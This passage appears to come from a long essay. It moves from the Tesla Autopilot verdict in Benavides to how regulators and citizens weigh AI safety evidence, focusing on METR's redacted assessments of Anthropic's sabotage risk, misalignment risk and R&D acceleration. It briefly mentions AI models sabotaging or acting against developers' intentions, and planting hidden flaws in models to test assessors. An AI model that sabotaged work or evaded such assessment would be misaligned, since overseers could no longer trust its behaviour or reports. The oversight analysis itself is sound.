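| Did the car do enough to keep McGee attentive? | Its logs showed that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention, and that he usually had it back within minutes | His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and only four car models then used cameras to watch the driver |
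| Should it have warned him or braked? | It detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but gave no warning and didn't brake | The detection came from a data-gathering mode that couldn't brake, and tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed that none could have avoided the crash |

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom excluded two of Moore's opinions, on Tesla's training of new owners and on its use of unfinished "beta" software, because he hadn't explained the basis for them. She allowed his opinion that a week-long lockout would have prevented the crash. Moore based it partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. The judge agreed that this was hardly a study, but thought that an engineer could rely on experience and that the weakness affected only the weight jurors should give the opinion. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a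 week-long lockout.

Tesla objected that judges may no longer leave flaws in an expert's method for the jury to weigh. It cited the committee's note on the 2023 change to Rule 702. The company also had a point about causation, since Cummings had conceded before the trial that it would be speculation to say McGee wouldn't have picked up his phone without Autopilot. Jurors therefore had to judge what a driver would have done with a different car, which they couldn't learn from any log.

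Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* reported on 1 August 2025 that the jury had found Tesla 33% to blame. The jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owed him 33% of that, $23.1 million. It owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

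The jurors' finding that Tesla was a third to blame fits the view that McGee caused most of the harm and the car's design made it more likely, but it doesn't show which expert they believed. Tesla argues that the jurors were punishing it for Elon Musk's boasts, for other crashes and for an accusation that it had hidden data. The jurors awarded Angulo more than the $54 million his lawyers had asked for, which gives this argument some support. But jurors acting on anger alone would probably have put more than a third of the fault on the company.

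Whether the victims could be blamed may also have mattered. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so jurors couldn't clear Tesla by blaming the victims.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, business groups argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary buyers in 2019 wouldn't have expected the missing features and that the verdict would discourage new safety technology. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia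 also asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would make the punitive damages about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

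## Whether the findings carry over to regulators and citizens judging AI safety

The jury in *Benavides* judged a driver-assistance system after a fatal crash, but regulators, politicians and voters often have to judge AI systems before anything has gone wrong. They rely on AI safety evidence, meaning test results, reports and arguments offered to show whether a system is safe enough to build, release or use. Few of them could run the tests themselves, so they are in much the same position as a juror listening to a fingerprint examiner, and they may make the same mistakes as mock jurors. But the mock jurors were judging fingerprints, bullets and DNA, so a finding about them carries over only if whatever caused it is also present when people judge AI safety evidence.

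### What officials and the public have to go on

AI developers write much of the evidence about safety themselves. They usually publish a model's test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports that rate the danger in words. In 2025 it rated the risk of sabotage by two of its models as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models and reviews what their developers say about them.

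Outside reviews can examine very different things. In September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed what Anthropic had written about the danger of its models acting against their developers' intentions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) followed in November. All three come from the nonprofit METR and concern Anthropic.

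| | What METR mainly worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Review and edit it before METR signed it off |
| October | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Veto or redact it (it redacted nothing) |
| November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redact any non-public information (it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative) |

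Anthropic later announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (mid-October 2026), that a METR team would get access like that of its own employees. Anthropic gave up any veto over what the team publishes and kept a right to redact only narrow kinds of information. METR describes Anthropic as having had a much wider right to redact for the November assessment, which had begun in August.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

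The November assessment is about how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. This matters for safety because people need time to test each model before the next one arrives. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team was at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and that its members' combined hours came to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Twice as Fast,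 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most, but not all, of the team reached this view.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR could publish its analysis of benchmark scores (results on standard tests), but not key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, or details of the bottlenecks that might slow the research down. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

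### Trusting the assessor when the evidence is missing

Mock jurors seem to rely on source cues such as credentials when they can't follow the testimony. Most readers of a technical report on AI can't follow it either. When parts of the report are redacted, nearly everybody has to decide whether to believe METR, including machine learning professors who could have followed the missing analysis. METR itself thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

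So the finding about credentials probably carries over to regulators and citizens, perhaps more strongly than to jurors, who at least hear the evidence. This is an inference, but readers of METR's work have argued about METR itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, although it used free access to the company's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

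In a courtroom, these would be questions about fees and loyalties. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, such questions did less to improve the students' discussion than an explanation of the flaws in the research. These questions deserve more weight here, because a critic who can't examine the analysis has little else to examine.

Some readers also made assumptions about the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. Garrett and Mitchell suspected that some of their mock jurors similarly assumed the prosecution must have other evidence. Mowshowitz has better grounds than those jurors, since METR reported that the missing material had informed it most. But METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so it may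 not all support the same conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

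In the firearms and fingerprint experiments, mock jurors mostly sorted an examiner's wording into "match" or "no match" and ignored differences in how sure the examiner sounded. This suggests that people who read the public sentence "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably remember "not yet" and forget how close the threshold was.

More cautious phrases would lose their caution in the same way. In June METR (2026) judged that the model Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model might still automate most of such a project, or all of it some of the time, or manage shorter ones without help. A reader who sorts models into those that can do research and those that can't would put Mythos 5 in the second group and miss these possibilities.

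Ordinary citizens may never see the qualifiers. According to the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The line omits "likely" and "on well-specified tasks" from the original finding, though METR thinks it uncertain how far gains on such tasks carry over to ordinary work. The experiments on wording are therefore a better guide to officials, who may read the original, than to people who hear about it on the news.

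### A number and what it leaves out

Mock jurors often behave as if a likelihood ratio of a million were less than ten. That finding doesn't carry over directly to METR's main result, which is a rate of progress, because "twice as fast" is easy to picture. METR's figures are more likely to mislead people in the way a DNA statistic misled Thompson and Newman's participants. They let it influence how likely they thought a laboratory mistake was, although the expert had told them that it didn't cover mistakes.

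| Estimate of Anthropic's recent progress | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, from everything it saw | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it) |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

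Readers who see a 95% confidence interval will probably assume that it covers all the uncertainty in the estimate. According to Brinsa, this one covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, and changing these can lower the estimate to 1.1, or almost no acceleration. METR also gave two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

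Another figure comes from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Quoting this as the speed of AI progress is the same kind of mistake as a juror taking evidence about who left a shoe print as evidence of guilt. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the two figures could both be right. Progress depends on better methods and on more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace through better methods alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This calculation rests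 on a very simple model of research, so its agreement with the polls is only suggestive.

The figure of two also matters because Anthropic's policy uses it. According to Cotra, the company passes its threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI plausibly explains the change. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. But METR attributed only about four fifths of the acceleration to AI, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Cotra also reports that Anthropic had written in a securities filing a few days earlier that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A reader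 who knew only the headline number could not have followed this dispute.

### Assessors without a test record

People seem to assume that forensic examiners are good at their jobs unless they hear otherwise. If regulators and citizens assume the same about AI assessors, they will trust those assessors whether or not anyone has measured their accuracy.

It isn't clear whether the findings carry over to regulators and citizens judging AI safety, because mock jurors gave much less weight to voice comparison, an unfamiliar method, than to fingerprints. Assessing AI models is a new field, and to most people it is probably more like voice comparison. Regulators and citizens might therefore trust assessors too little, though the jury research isn't enough to predict this firmly.

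METR lists reasons why the true acceleration could be higher or lower than its estimate, but these doubts don't give an error rate. Measuring an error rate requires test cases with known answers. For some kinds of assessment, researchers could make these by training several models to have a hidden flaw and mixing them with sound ones. They could then count how often assessors find the flaw and how often they report one that isn't there. Nobody can make such test cases for the speed of Anthropic's research, but METR could publish forecasts and score them later.

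A test record would also help people interpret results that seem uninformative. In June METR gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. That resembles the firearms examiner's "inconclusive", which turned out to be fairly strong evidence of innocence. Testers are more likely to be unable to set a limit when the model is very capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens 80% of the time with a model well ahead of expectations and 20% of the time with an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio is then 4 in favour of the more capable model. METR had other information, including some from Anthropic, which suggested that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend. But a reader who had only the test result should have become more worried, and might easily have dismissed it instead.

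### A critic who has seen the files

METR has also pointed out weaknesses in technical evidence for readers, as a good cross-examiner does for a jury. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk that AI would automate research. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

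The miscounted answer is the sort of flaw that mock jurors can grasp once a lawyer points it out, like the missing control group in the rat study. It also shows why readers need more than the assessor's conclusion, since someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that METR thought the evidence inadequate.

No one with the same access has made a comparable challenge to the November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Outside critics can question METR's independence or the public benchmark analysis, but they can't check for miscounted answers in data they haven't seen.

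Experiments on AI debate test the value of an opponent in a setting closer to judging AI safety than a mock trial is. AI researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read, while two language models that had read them argued for opposite answers. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help. Part of that gain must come from learning something about the story. Rahman and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where participants judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers arguing against each other or one adviser alone. Debate improved accuracy by about 10%.

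These results fit Salerno and colleagues' finding that people judge better once somebody has explained what is wrong with the weaker side. But both AI experiments used questions with known answers, and in the first experiment the two models had read the same story. A critic of the November assessment would have seen little more than a summary of the evidence behind it.

### Regulators, MPs and newspaper readers

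Members of parliament may be the closest match to jurors. They have to judge many subjects without special training, and they depend on witnesses who know much more than they do. Unlike jurors, they can write to a witness's employer and ask for what is missing. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked for an unredacted copy. White refused on 4 December, accepting that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity doesn't rule out confidential disclosure to a committee. For now, the committee has the same gaps in its evidence as everyone else.

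Regulators differ from jurors more than citizens do. They have staff and time, and they judge the same few companies repeatedly, which may be their most useful advantage. A juror usually hears a witness once, but a regulator can compare Anthropic's next statement with the miscounted survey answer and the public "not yet". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of this kind of follow-up. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

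Professional readers can make the same mistakes as jurors. When Kovera and McAuliff tested Florida judges, the judges were no more likely to admit a sound study than a flawed one. Repeated contact can also create the kind of ties that Gyges objects to in METR. A body that employs its own AI testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, should do better than one staffed mainly by lawyers. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the institute and four AI companies to its October hearing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

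Unlike jurors, citizens have no opposing lawyer to question a safety report for them, no judge to instruct them, and no decision they have to reach, so many will reasonably read only the headline. Jury experiments probably overstate how carefully citizens read, since mock jurors have to go through the whole case.

Citizens' juries fill part of this gap by bringing together a small group meant to reflect the public, which hears witnesses and answers a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days. They compared AI systems that were more accurate with systems that could better explain their decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy in two medical cases, but valued explanations as much or more in two cases outside medicine. This shows that lay people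 given time can weigh a difficult choice about AI and treat different uses differently. But the jurors took each system's accuracy as given, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a badly supported figure.

### What the research would recommend

Assessors should publish error rates where they can measure them. Experiments partly support this, since error rates and poor test scores both made mock jurors more cautious. Applying that result to readers of AI safety evidence is an inference. Good scores may do little to raise these readers' trust, just as fingerprint examiners' good scores did little to raise mock jurors' trust.

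Governments could also pay for a challenger, a second team to look for flaws in the developer's case and the assessor's. Mock jury and debate experiments have both found that people can judge better when someone exposes a flaw. But Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert made mock jurors doubt good and bad research alike, so a paid critic who attacked every report wouldn't help people tell good reports from bad ones. The experiments also imply that the challenger needs to point to specific flaws, which requires access to the redacted evidence. This is again an inference, since the mock jurors and debate judges weren't reading redacted reports.

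The easiest step would be to give officials and members of the public two versions of a report like Anthropic's from February, one with its survey flaws and one with a better survey, and see whether the better one persuades them more. Each version could come with or without a critic's note, as in the comparison of Warning A and Warning B, so that researchers don't mistake a general fall in trust for better judgement. Participants should say both what they believe and what they would do, such as delay a release, because mock jurors' verdicts often don't match their ratings.

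The researchers should vary the evidence because people's conclusions alone show little about how they weighed it. Lifland and colleagues, who hadn't expected so much acceleration, responded to METR's estimate by moving their forecast for AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Mowshowitz, who had expected it, changed his mind only slightly. They could have given the report the same weight but started from different odds. The researchers could also show the key evidence to some readers and black it out for others. If readers trusted both versions equally, a developer could hide weak evidence without losing much credibility.
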